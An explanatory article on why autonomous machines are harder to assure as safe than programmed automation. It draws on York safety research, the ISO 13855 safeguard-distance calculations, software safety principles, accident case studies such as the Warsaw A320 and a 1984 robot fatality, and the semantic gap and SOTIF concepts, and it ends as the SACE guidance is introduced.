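# Why machines that make decisions are harder to show safe than pre-programmed automation

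## What separates a machine that decides from one that follows a program?

Safety assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers need this confidence before they let people work beside a machine that could injure them, and how they build it depends on how well they can predict what the machine will do. In 2019, Richard Hawkins and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York in England, contrasted machines that take over decisions from people with a machine tool. Engineers know the path of the tool's cutting head, so they can predict where it will be. A machine that makes decisions is much harder to predict, and therefore harder to assess.

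Much of the subject's vocabulary also comes from York, where the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) published a glossary. AAIP's *Body of Knowledge definitions* defines a hazard as a system condition that can lead to an accident through a sequence of ordinary events. A robot arm swinging at full speed with a worker inside its reach is a hazard, even though nothing has broken and nobody has been hurt. Risk is the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability. Engineers verify a machine by checking it against its specification, and validate the specification by asking whether it was the right one.

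They set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The environment matters as much as the machine. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that helps the residents of a retirement home. It may be physically the same as a robot in a factory, but the hazards and the measures against them differ. A safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, sensibly advises teams to look for evidence against their own systems too, since a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough.

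### Automatic and autonomous

AAIP calls a machine automatic if it can operate independently of human control, and autonomous if it can make decisions free from human control. Engineers fix the behaviour of programmed automation in advance and know what it is. Examples include milling machines, robots that weld behind a fence and vehicles that follow a wire in the factory floor. An autonomous system makes decisions that a person would otherwise have made, free from direct human control. Examples include a factory robot that chooses its own path around a worker and a car that drives itself.

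All software makes decisions in the sense that it takes one branch or another whenever it reaches an "if", and the controller of a milling machine does this constantly. AAIP accepts this, but is concerned with decisions that people might otherwise have taken and that require intelligence, an understanding of the situation and some freedom to choose. Examples are stopping at a red light and judging that a shape beside the road is a person and not a lamp-post. AAIP acknowledges that referring to human decisions draws no sharp line. A kettle that switches itself off, for example, does a job that somebody once did by standing over it, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous. AAIP suggests calling it automatic.

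The glossary therefore gives three marks of a machine that decides. It works in an open environment, meaning one whose contents and events nobody can fully list or control in advance. Its range of options is very large and may be unlimited. It also faces considerable uncertainty about what the situation is or what to do.

The kettle has none of these marks. It responds to one physical quantity, its only options are to stay on or switch off, and there is little doubt about whether the water is boiling. To stop at a red light, a car has to find the signal among brake lamps and shop signs, establish that the signal governs its own lane, and choose how hard to brake with a lorry close behind. It also has to account for a police officer who may be waving traffic through.

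All three marks are matters of degree, so some machines will be hard to classify. This is not a serious problem for AAIP's guidance, because its researchers organise it around the difficulties themselves, such as whether the environment is open or closed, and pay little attention to how a machine is labelled.

Dstl instead draws the line at artificial intelligence, and its guide defines an autonomous system as one that uses AI to determine its own course of action. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the guide defines AI as any technique that lets computers do tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence, which could include a route planner that an engineer wrote by hand. Dstl more usefully explains why the distinction matters to anyone who has to sign a safety case. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. If a crate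 falls into a factory aisle, a vehicle that follows a wire stops and waits for someone to move the crate, whereas an autonomous vehicle finds a way round, along a path that no engineer has inspected. The factory bought the vehicle for this ability, which also makes its behaviour hard to vouch for.

### From sensing to acting

Choosing the vehicle's path is one step in a cycle that McDermid and colleagues use to describe autonomous systems: sense, understand, decide, act. The machine first measures its surroundings, for example by using a barometer to measure air pressure. It then works out more abstract properties from the measurements, such as altitude from air pressure, after correcting for temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The measured and derived properties together make up a world model, the machine's internal picture of its situation. The machine uses this model to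 choose a course of action, then carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, or the machine's place in them, so the machine has to measure again. A raspberry-picking robot repeats the cycle until it has picked all the ripe berries.

In one cycle, a mobile robot in a factory might measure several hundred distances with a laser scanner. Its software groups some of them into a shape two metres ahead, classifies the shape as a person walking to the left, and estimates where she will be in a second. A planner compares several paths and picks one that passes behind her, and the motors turn the wheels. She then stops to pick up a glove, so the next cycle starts with a different scene.

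The robot can make two separate kinds of mistake, and McDermid and colleagues propose a safety analysis for each. Its world model may be false, as when the software mistakes a crouching worker for a crate. Or the model may be accurate but the choice bad, as when the robot registers the worker correctly but passes so close that she steps back into the path of a forklift. A milling machine leaves much less to analyse, because its engineers did the understanding and deciding before anyone switched it on. Burton and McDermid (2023) also warn in *Closing the gaps*, a white paper distributed by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, that uncertainties may accumulate from one step to the next until the behaviour of the whole system looks random or changes abruptly.

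McDermid and colleagues regard deciding as the most fundamental safety problem of the four steps. Someone driving from York to London starts with only a loosely defined goal and fills in the details on the way, such as where to overtake and when to let a bus pull out. A machine that takes over the driving has to settle those details without what the driver learned from growing up among people, including what a bus is for. Its designers cannot write down every detail either, so there is a gap between the behaviour they intend and the behaviour they specify, which safety engineers call a semantic gap.

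### A railway without drivers

Removing the human operator does not by itself make a machine hard to show safe. The Docklands Light Railway in east London opened in 1987 with automatic train operation. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, it began with fixed-block signalling, which divides the track into sections and normally admits one train at a time to each. McDermid and colleagues count the railway among the autonomous systems with good safety records, and they point to its surroundings, where physical barriers restrict people's access to the tracks and signalling controls train movements.

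By York's three criteria, a Docklands train is barely autonomous. It can only speed up, slow down or stop on a fixed track. It does not have to judge whether a person beside the track is about to cross, because the railway was built to keep people away from the track.

The railway's safety record is not perfect. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2010) reported that a train from Bank to Lewisham derailed on 10 March 2009 as it crossed a set of points just north of West India Quay station. The 80 passengers and the passenger service agent on board were unhurt. McDermid and colleagues give no accident rates for the railway, so the example illustrates their argument but does not show how much the controlled track contributed to safety. Still, engineers could do without a driver on a guarded track decades before they could on an ordinary street, which suggests that the controlled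 track helped.

### Open surroundings and learned rules

Streets are open environments, and the software that copes with them usually contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Because a self-driving car combines an open environment with a learned component, it is easy to blame one for trouble the other causes. Either can occur without the other, as the machines in this table show.

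| | Engineers wrote the rules | Some rules came from training on data |
|---|---|---|
| Closed surroundings | A Docklands train running between signals on a guarded track | A fenced robot arm that recognises parts on a belt after training on photographs |
| Open surroundings | A factory vehicle that steers around workers using laser distances and hand-written rules | A self-driving car that detects pedestrians with a trained network |

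The fenced arm may mistake one part for another, and its engineers may be unable to explain why, but the fence still keeps people out of reach. The factory vehicle has no learned components, and an inspector can read every line of its code, but its engineers cannot list every arrangement of workers, pallets and half-open doors that it will meet. They can narrow the list by stating an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to work safely (for road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain), but even then they cannot complete it.

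In *What's Really Different with AI*, a 2025 position paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue that engineers should trace each risk to its cause, separating the risks of an open world from those of machine learning. They come from the Technical University of Braunschweig and from companies that include Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN. Developers cannot foresee every situation in an open world, and the resulting risk remains however they build the software. Machine learning adds risk because a network may have up to trillions of interacting parameters that no engineer can follow, and because its output may change sharply after a slight change in the input.

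The paper's worked example is a car driving past a row of parked vehicles, too fast to stop, while a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into the road. In the paper's analysis, the fault lies in a specification that never mentioned hidden areas where people might be standing, whether engineers wrote the car's rules by hand or trained them. If the car uses learned components, the engineers must also correct the training data so that it includes scenes with the hidden areas labelled.

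Nolte and colleagues offer no experiment, and they describe the example as hypothetical. They also concede that the two sources interact, since it is hard to tell whether training data represents a world that nobody can fully describe. Their main point still holds because it is more logical than empirical. Developers can neither write a rule for a situation they cannot foresee nor collect data on it. A manufacturer that replaced its neural network with readable rules would therefore remove one difficulty and keep the other. McDermid and colleagues similarly rank machine learning as a secondary, though very important, challenge.

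The argument is also a reason not to use "AI" as the dividing line between easy and hard cases. Nolte and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system so broadly that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could qualify. They prefer the wording of ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, which reserves the term for models that human knowledge does not completely define. Even that narrower definition separates only the columns of the table, not the rows.

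### Degrees of autonomy

Sorting machines into four cells is crude, because surroundings can be more or less open and rules more or less learned. In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) grade a machine on eight scales, each from 0 to 5, and plot the result on a chart with eight axes. The ends of each scale show roughly what it measures.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
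| Underspecification | Engineers have encoded all requirements as instructions or rules | Engineers have mostly stated high-level objectives |
| Adaptiveness | Works only where nothing is uncertain or changes | Adapts to many foreseen changes in advance and copes with several unforeseen ones |
| Breadth of functionality | Does one type of task | Does many types of task, or variants of them |
| Depth of functionality | Task has one routine step | Task has many very complex steps |
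| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | Unbounded kinds of things and interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change during operation | At least two of the frequency, speed and size of changes are high |
| Independence from intervention | Cannot function without continuous human intervention | Needs no intervention in any intended setting |
| Independence from oversight | People monitor it continuously | People review it only after accidents and incidents |

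Six levels on each of eight scales allow 6⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 million. Most industries instead use a single scale of "levels of autonomy". Porter and colleagues object that the same level can mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car has a person ready to take over, while a Level 3 ship, on one of the maritime scales, does not. They also object that a low level can suggest low risk even when the machine works in fast-changing surroundings or follows rules that nobody wrote down. The Docklands train has the opposite mismatch, because it would score high on independence from intervention but low on underspecification and environmental diversity. A single number cannot express that combination.

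The scales can also reveal a bad match between a machine and its workplace. One of the people who tried them gave the example of a rigidly specified system in a very dynamic setting. A vehicle following a fixed program in a busy warehouse would fit that description, so programmed automation is not necessarily the safe choice.

How well the scales work in practice is less certain. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tested them in two rounds, and 15 thought the framework could be useful in their own work. Eight of the 16 came from healthcare and only one from manufacturing. Porter and colleagues asked them about ease of use and usefulness, but did not ask whether two people would give the same machine the same scores. Another problem for safety work is that the two environmental scales cover only what the machine can perceive. A robot that cannot detect an overhead hoist gets no higher score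 for working underneath one, although the hoist can still hit it.

The engineers Burton and McDermid would rather speak of increasing levels of automation than of "autonomy", because "autonomy" could imply that a system can adapt its own goals. They think nobody should consider such a system for safety-related tasks in open and changing surroundings, even if it were feasible, since engineers would have to show that each new goal was appropriate as well as that the machine pursued it safely. An ordinary self-driving car doesn't raise this problem, because it chooses its lane and speed while the passenger chooses the destination. Burton and McDermid also recognise that people in rail and manufacturing already call machines in fairly controlled settings "fully autonomous", and they describe a spectrum from those machines to the car.

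McDermid himself has not kept to the stricter usage. In the 2024 article, he and his colleagues put "autonomy" in the title and first define an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control, which is almost word for word the AAIP glossary's definition of "automatic". They then refine the definition to cover machines that work in complex, changing or partly observable surroundings and pursue objectives that people can define only partly or implicitly. A Docklands train meets the first definition but falls well short of the second.

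## How is a machine with fixed, known motion shown to be safe?

According to Hawkins and McDermid's 2019 report, engineers have to do three things before they can claim that a machine is safe. First, they define safe behaviour for every situation the machine will meet. Second, they build a machine that behaves this way and prove that it does. Third, they find out what could still go wrong and control it.

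Showing that a machine is safe is manageable when engineers know its motion in advance. They can plot the path of a milling machine's head before the motor starts, so they can define safe behaviour in a sentence: the cutter stays inside a certain box, and it does not turn while anybody can reach into the box. They can prove that the machine meets this definition by measuring the head's travel and testing the guard around it. Few things could go wrong, such as a motor overrunning, a tool snapping or a door switch sticking, so engineers can work through them all in a meeting.

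Engineers have long-standing methods for drawing up such lists. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they ask, for each part of the design, what would happen if a speed, flow or signal were too high, too late or missing.

### A milling machine, a fenced robot and a guided vehicle

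Hawkins and McDermid's examples of programmed automation are a computer-controlled milling machine, a robot on a production line and a vehicle that follows set routes through a factory. Engineers rely on software for more of the protection in each successive example, so they need more evidence about the software.

A milling machine can injure an operator who touches the spinning cutter. Its makers enclose the cutter and fit the door with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. Most of the evidence for safety is physical. Drawings show that the enclosure surrounds the cutter's whole path, and a test shows that the cutter stops before anyone who opens the door can reach it. If the switch cuts the power directly, a mistake in the cutting program may ruin the workpiece, but the door and switch still protect the operator, so engineers need little evidence about the program.

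A production-line robot has a longer reach, and it can strike workers or pin them against something solid. A fence with an interlocked gate keeps people out. Parts must pass through an opening in the fence, so engineers often put a light curtain across it, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks a beam. They need a map of everywhere any part of the robot can go, a measured stopping time and a calculation of how far away the curtain must be. If a programmable controller reads the signals from the gate and the curtain, they also need evidence that its software will always act on them.

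A guided vehicle can run somebody over or crush them against a rack, and because it moves around the factory, a single fence cannot enclose the hazard. In Hawkins and McDermid's example, engineers verify the vehicle's paths beforehand, set exclusion zones that people must stay out of, and use light curtains to detect anyone who enters. The steering and speed software is also part of the protection, because a vehicle that strays a metre from its path may leave its exclusion zone. The engineers therefore need evidence about the software as well as the floor plan. The vehicle has a limited number of paths, so they can test all of them by sending it along every metre, loaded and empty, and measuring how far it strays.

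### How far away a light curtain must stand

The distance between a light curtain and a robot is a good example of what known motion allows. Engineers calculate it with a formula from ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards, whose current edition dates from November 2024. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, both give it in this form:

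S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the distance from the curtain to the nearest point where the robot could hurt someone. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when a beam is interrupted until the robot stops moving. D (written D with the subscript DS in the standard) allows for how far someone can reach past the curtain before it detects them, and Z covers measurement errors and similar uncertainties.

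Suppose the robot takes half a second to stop. The standard's walking speed is 1.6 metres per second, so a person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. If the curtain were any closer, they could walk into a moving arm. The standard also has a faster speed, 2 metres per second, for hands and arms. According to Pilz, engineers may use the walking speed instead if the faster one gives a distance of more than half a metre. Here the faster speed gives 1 metre, so they can use 0.8 metres.

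The allowance for reach can be as large as the walking distance. DGUV gives 388 millimetres for equipment that reliably detects an object 55 millimetres across, because a forearm and outstretched hand can get through before being detected. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 millimetres across, a whole arm can get through, and the allowance rises to 850 millimetres. The curtain in the example would have to stand about 1.19 metres from the danger in the first case and 1.65 metres in the second, before engineers add anything for Z.

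DGUV works through a similar case, in which a camera system above a robot monitors the space around it and the robot stops in 0.3 seconds. A person walks 480 millimetres in that time. DGUV adds 388 for reach, 50 for uncertainty about the person's position and 55 because the system may not detect a body part until it is completely inside the monitored space. The total is 973 millimetres.

Engineers can measure the stopping time. Pilz instructs them to use the highest of ten measurements, or to add together the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop, and a margin.

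With a guided vehicle, the calculation must account for the movement of both the machine and the person. *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), from the British standards body BSI, lists a calculation for mobile machines among the main changes in the current edition. It adds the distance that the machine travels before it stops. For example, a vehicle might move at a steady 1 metre per second, with a safety system that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.1 metres before the brakes act and 0.25 metres during the half-second of braking. A person walks 0.96 metres in the same 0.6 seconds. Together they could close a gap of 1.31 metres, to which engineers add the allowances for reach and uncertainty.

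These distances protect people who behave roughly as the standard expects. The previous edition (ISO, 2010) excluded running, jumping and falling, and the current formula still uses a walking speed. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in half a second, which is more than the 1.19-metre margin. ISO (2024) also excludes anything the machine throws out, so a curtain at the right distance does not protect against a casting that slips from the gripper. Within those limits, engineers can measure or look up every number in the formula because they know where the danger zone ends. When a robot chooses its own path, they have no fixed edge to measure from unless they limit its movement or recalculate the separation as the person moves.

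### Principles for software

The calculation is worthless if the controller's software ignores the curtain. Engineers in different industries follow different software standards, among them DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), reduced what these standards have in common to "4+1" principles, which in paraphrase are:

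- **Principle 1:** engineers define safety requirements that address the ways in which the software could contribute to the system's hazards.
- **Principle 2:** they preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
- **Principle 3:** they satisfy the requirements.
- **Principle 4:** they identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- **Principle 4+1:** they establish as much confidence in the other principles as the software's contribution to the system's risk calls for.

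Under Principle 1, "the controller software shall be free of errors" is a poor requirement because it identifies no hazard and nobody can test it. "The robot shall stand still within half a second of the interruption of a beam" is a good one. Hawkins and colleagues show why the specific failure matters with the example of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients. These pumps have suffered from "key bounce", in which the software registers one key press as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may get 100. Engineers who have identified this failure can write a requirement against it.

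The half-second requirement also shows how Principle 2 works. Engineers might allow 0.05 seconds for the curtain, 0.05 for the controller and 0.4 for the brakes, and then require the controller's programmers to meet the 0.05-second limit. The engineers keep records that link the hazard to each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This traceability lets an inspector find the code that deals with any hazard, or find out why a line of code is there.

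The links do not show whether the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original one. Suppose the team measured a braking time of 0.4 seconds with an empty gripper. The arm takes longer to stop when it holds a heavy casting, so every component could meet its own requirement while the robot violates the original one. Hawkins and colleagues found that the standards all call for traceability but put little emphasis on recording the reasons behind it or on preserving intent.

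For Principle 3, engineers combine several kinds of check because each has gaps. They review the code, run tests, and measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests have exercised. Even full coverage does not show that the program is right, because a test cannot exercise a branch that somebody forgot to write. Engineers also use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it and looks for faults such as a number too large for the memory set aside for it. For the most critical software, they may prove mathematically that the program's logic meets its specification, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that the proof depends on the accuracy of the model and leaves out the hardware. Their example of inadequate checking is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. A probable cause was a software error that shut down the descent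 engines too early, and the testers had not properly checked how the software responded to brief, false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 deals with hazards that the design itself introduces. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. An accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in motion, had failed about four years earlier. The software had disregarded it, as specified, and used a backup. But after a restart, the software no longer had any record of the failure. When the backup failed too, the software used the first accelerometer's false readings as if they were correct. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned to Perth. Foreseeing this hazard required someone to consider how a restart would affect the record of failed parts. Hawkins and colleagues consider this kind of analysis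 the least discussed part of the standards, which mostly assign hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole system.

The third edition of IEC 61508 may improve matters a little. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the text of the third edition's software part closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026), engineers will analyse software failures while they design the software's architecture, whereas the second edition left that analysis to the later assessment of functional safety. The new edition also adds requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after a change to check that it has not broken anything.

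### How much evidence is enough

Principle 4+1 is the reason for integrity levels, which set how rigorous the development and evidence for a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding. Engineers choose a level according to how much the function has to reduce the risk. If an unguarded robot would injure someone once in ten years, and the factory will accept one such injury in ten thousand years, the safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of a thousand. Other standards use different criteria. Hawkins and colleagues note that the aviation standard gives more weight to the severity of the harm, while the one for cars includes whether the driver could still control the vehicle.

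Two systems illustrate the choice. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the single source of control over the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. If it fails, the crew may lose the aircraft, so it had to reach the highest level of assurance, and its engineers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a computerised system shuts down the reactor in an emergency, but a hard-wired system backs it up. Their failures are independent enough that engineers could divide the risk between them and accept less evidence about the software. For the same reason, engineers need little evidence about the milling machine's program when a simple switch cuts the power.

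There is dispute over whether a SIL provides the confidence it is meant to provide. Engineers usually specify the integrity of a whole system in numbers such as failure rates (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, *Software safety*, 2010). For software, however, most standards prescribe a development process for each level. As a result, engineers justify the software mainly by showing that they followed the standard, with test results and other evidence in support (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, *Software Safety Arguments*). A careful process makes errors less likely, but it does not show how often the program will fail. *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* (Hawkins and Kelly) argues that engineers can judge whether evidence is sufficient only against the specific claim it is meant to support.

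Engineers who lack a failure rate for the software can also end up improving the wrong part of the machine. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a simple fault tree in which an accident happens if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the separate part 10⁻⁵. Engineers sometimes fill in the missing software rate with an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. The joint failure then looks negligible, so they improve the separate part. If the evidence about the software supports only 10⁻², the joint failure has a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the separate part, and they should address the joint failure first.

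### Testing every possible input

For some small programs, engineers can do better than estimate. Ashmore, who worked at Dstl, considered software that takes three 8-bit integers and three 1-bit flags. In a robot cell the integers might be the arm's speed, its position and the weight in its gripper, while the flags record whether the gate is closed, the light curtain is clear and the emergency stop is released. Each integer has 2⁸ = 256 possible values and each flag has two, so the number of different inputs is

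2⁸ × 2⁸ × 2⁸ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2²⁷ = 134,217,728.

Ashmore's test set-up, which he had used on a control algorithm already in service, ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A computer with 32 cores would run 10,240 a second and finish the whole set in about 3 hours and 38 minutes, though Ashmore says only that it would take less than 24 hours. Checking the outputs takes up most of that time. Automatic tests need an oracle, a separate means of working out the correct output, and Ashmore used an executable version of the formal specification. Without the oracle, the control software ran about a million cases a second on each core, so the same computer could run the whole set in about four seconds.

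Running every possible case gives engineers about the strongest evidence they can have about a program, because they don't have to guess how it handles untested cases. This evidence holds only if the test computer behaves like the one in the machine, the output depends only on the current inputs, and the specification is right. A program that remembers earlier inputs, as the accelerometer software did, can respond to the same input in different ways. Any mistake in the specification will also be in the oracle, so the tests won't catch it.

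Testing every combination of inputs also quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. A fourth 8-bit integer makes the test 256 times longer, extending it to 39 days, and a fifth extends it to 27 years. A mobile robot that reads several hundred laser distances in every cycle has far too many possible inputs to test this way. For software that shuts a machine down when it becomes dangerous, Ashmore suggests testing all the inputs that should trigger a shutdown, if there are only a few million. Engineers must then consider separately what happens if the software stops the machine without cause. In other cases they have to rely on a sample of inputs, and no practical amount of sample testing can establish a very low failure rate.

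### Accidents with programmed machines

Programmed machines still kill people, sometimes while working exactly as specified. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, failed to slow down in time and hit an embankment beyond the runway, killing two of the 70 people on board. Hawkins and colleagues trace the accident to how engineers had translated a sensible requirement that the aircraft's spoilers (wing panels that help it slow down) and thrust reversers must never deploy in the air. Put simply, the software treated the aircraft as being on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Either condition released the spoilers, but only the weight condition released the reversers.

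The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right because they expected a crosswind, and it touched down on one side only. The wheels on that side skimmed over the water and did not reach 72 knots. Neither condition held, so the software did not deploy the spoilers or the reversers at touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The logic would have passed a test of every possible input, because the mistake was in the specification. A machine that makes no decisions can therefore still have a semantic gap, although this one lay in two conditions that an investigator could read and an engineer could correct.

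Most people killed by factory robots were within the robot's reach. The first such death that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated followed an accident in a metal-casting plant on 21 July 1984. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a press, in a fixed cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. The factory had put up a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but the rail left openings 32 inches (81 centimetres) wide at one end and 19 inches (48 centimetres) wide at the other.

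A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience entered the robot's work area while it was running, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air gun. A colleague at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes, went to look, and found him pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole. The robot had stalled against his body and was still pressing on his chest. His co-workers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, gave up, and fetched another from a second robot. The director of manufacturing then freed him, but he died five days later.

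NIOSH reported no malfunction. The robot's next movement was predictable, but the safeguards did not cover every place where that movement was dangerous. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), a warning to employers, explains that the back of the robot moved outside the arm's working zone, in a space the operator apparently thought was safe. The rail protected only two sides, and the interlock could detect only people who used the gate. Factories installed such poles to stop an arm that went out of control, but the robot crushed the operator against this one.

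The investigators concluded that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. He had finished a week's training on the robot only three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him to stay out. That conclusion seems too lenient towards the factory, since co-workers had previously seen him inside while the robot was running, and the openings were wide enough to walk through. After his death, the company put up a fence that closed the openings. NIOSH recommended fences with interlocked gates, backed by sensors that stop the robot whenever a person crosses the barrier.

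Later deaths follow a similar pattern. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries. Of the 41, 34 involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence does little to protect technicians who have to work inside it, so their safety depends on shutting off the power and locking it off.

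*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counted 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022, of which 54 involved stationary robots and 23 involved mobile ones. These counts are not adjusted for the number of robots in use or the hours people spent near them, so they cannot show whether stationary robots are more or less dangerous than mobile ones.

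## What has to be specified when the machine decides?

The faulty logic in the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw consisted of two conditions, so investigators could find the mistake by reading them. A machine that makes its own decisions needs a much longer specification, because engineers have to state what counts as safe in every situation where it may have to choose. Nobody had to write this down when people made those decisions.

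A worker passing a screwdriver to a colleague at an assembly bench holds it by the blade so that she can take the handle, waits until her hand is free, and pulls back if she reaches across him for a bolt. His employer gave him some training, but probably no written rule for any of this. The factory relies on his skill and his awareness of what is going on around him. If a robot arm takes over the job, its engineers must turn that awareness into requirements, and they need evidence that the arm will meet them in each situation it may encounter.

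Drivers use the same kind of unwritten knowledge. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which a car's sensors report similar stretches of free road. In one, the car is on a motorway beside a queue of traffic, and it can use the space. In the other, it is passing a school just after lessons have ended, with a school bus waiting on the left and parked vehicles on the right. Children may step out from between the vehicles, so even the legal speed may be too fast. Whether the day is a weekday or a holiday also matters. Ullrich and colleagues think human drivers are still better at combining such clues. Engineers who want the car to slow down outside the school have to work out which clues matter and specify them, or get the same behaviour some other way.

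### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) examined the semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour from the viewpoints of engineering, medicine, law and philosophy. They explain that designers' intentions are partly implicit and ambiguous, and more varied than any specification a programmer could work from. They note that the gap exists in all complex systems, and attribute its growth in autonomous ones to the environment, the system itself and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

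The environment is too complex to describe in full, and it keeps changing. New kinds of transport appear in cities, for example, and people may behave differently once automated vehicles are on the road. The system is complex too, since it needs several types of sensor to make up for one another's weaknesses and software to predict what people will do. It may also have to adapt when its users change their minds.

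A machine that makes decisions takes on tasks that used to require human interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law. A driver may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, although the traffic rules forbid this. A car that always obeyed the line might stop where nobody expects it to and be hit from behind. The goals a machine is given are often incomplete too, as in the drive from York to London that McDermid and colleagues describe. "Hand over the screwdriver" is a good enough instruction for a person, but it leaves out almost everything that makes the handover safe.

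A specification can leave out part of what the designers intended, as an example from intensive care shows. The AI Clinician is software that advises doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables to place each patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The designers intended it to help cure patients, but they could specify only a set of actions likely to move patients towards states with better scores. As Burton and colleagues point out, the software has only the figures in the electronic record, and some of the fluid that patients lose is never recorded. It might therefore recommend more fluid even when any doctor could see that the patient was already waterlogged.

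Engineers can narrow the gap by restricting the machine. They can confine a car to mapped streets, limit what its learned components do, or keep a person in charge of the final decision. For the robot arm, they might fix the handover in one place and have the worker press a button when she is ready. Each restriction shortens the specification but makes the machine less useful. Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax such restrictions gradually as they collect evidence from operation, so the specification will keep changing after release. They also argue that the same three causes make it harder to hold anyone morally responsible for an accident, a problem called the responsibility gap.

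### Harm when nothing has broken

A gap in the specification can hurt someone even when every part of the machine is working. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers only hazards that arise from malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause harm without a malfunction. Carmakers call this field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

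A functional insufficiency may do no harm for years. It becomes dangerous when the system meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. Suppose the robot arm finds the worker's hands by their colour, which works reliably until somebody puts on blue gloves. The software's dependence on colour is an insufficiency of performance, and the gloves are the triggering condition.

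The arm may also have an insufficiency of specification. If its engineers required the gripper to stay at least 20 centimetres from the worker's body, the arm can obey this rule and still stab her with a screwdriver that sticks out 25 centimetres from the gripper. The long screwdriver is the triggering condition. An inspector who took the arm apart after either accident would find nothing broken.

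ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its concepts fit other machines. At Warsaw, the insufficiency was in the two conditions the software used to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, and a one-sided landing on a wet runway triggered it.

When Burton and colleagues wrote in 2019, work on SOTIF still concentrated on driver assistance. The 2022 standard also covers cars that drive themselves, and Burton and McDermid think open surroundings and artificial intelligence make safety especially uncertain for the class of risks it addresses. McDermid and colleagues note that such standards generally set goals and describe the methods of assessment only in broad terms. An engineer can therefore agree that the arm should have no dangerous insufficiencies without knowing how to look for them.

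### Describing where the machine will work

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at York (2026) propose a more detailed procedure in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE has eight stages, which engineers carry out alongside an ordinary safety process, returning to earlier stages whenever they discover something that changes the analysis.

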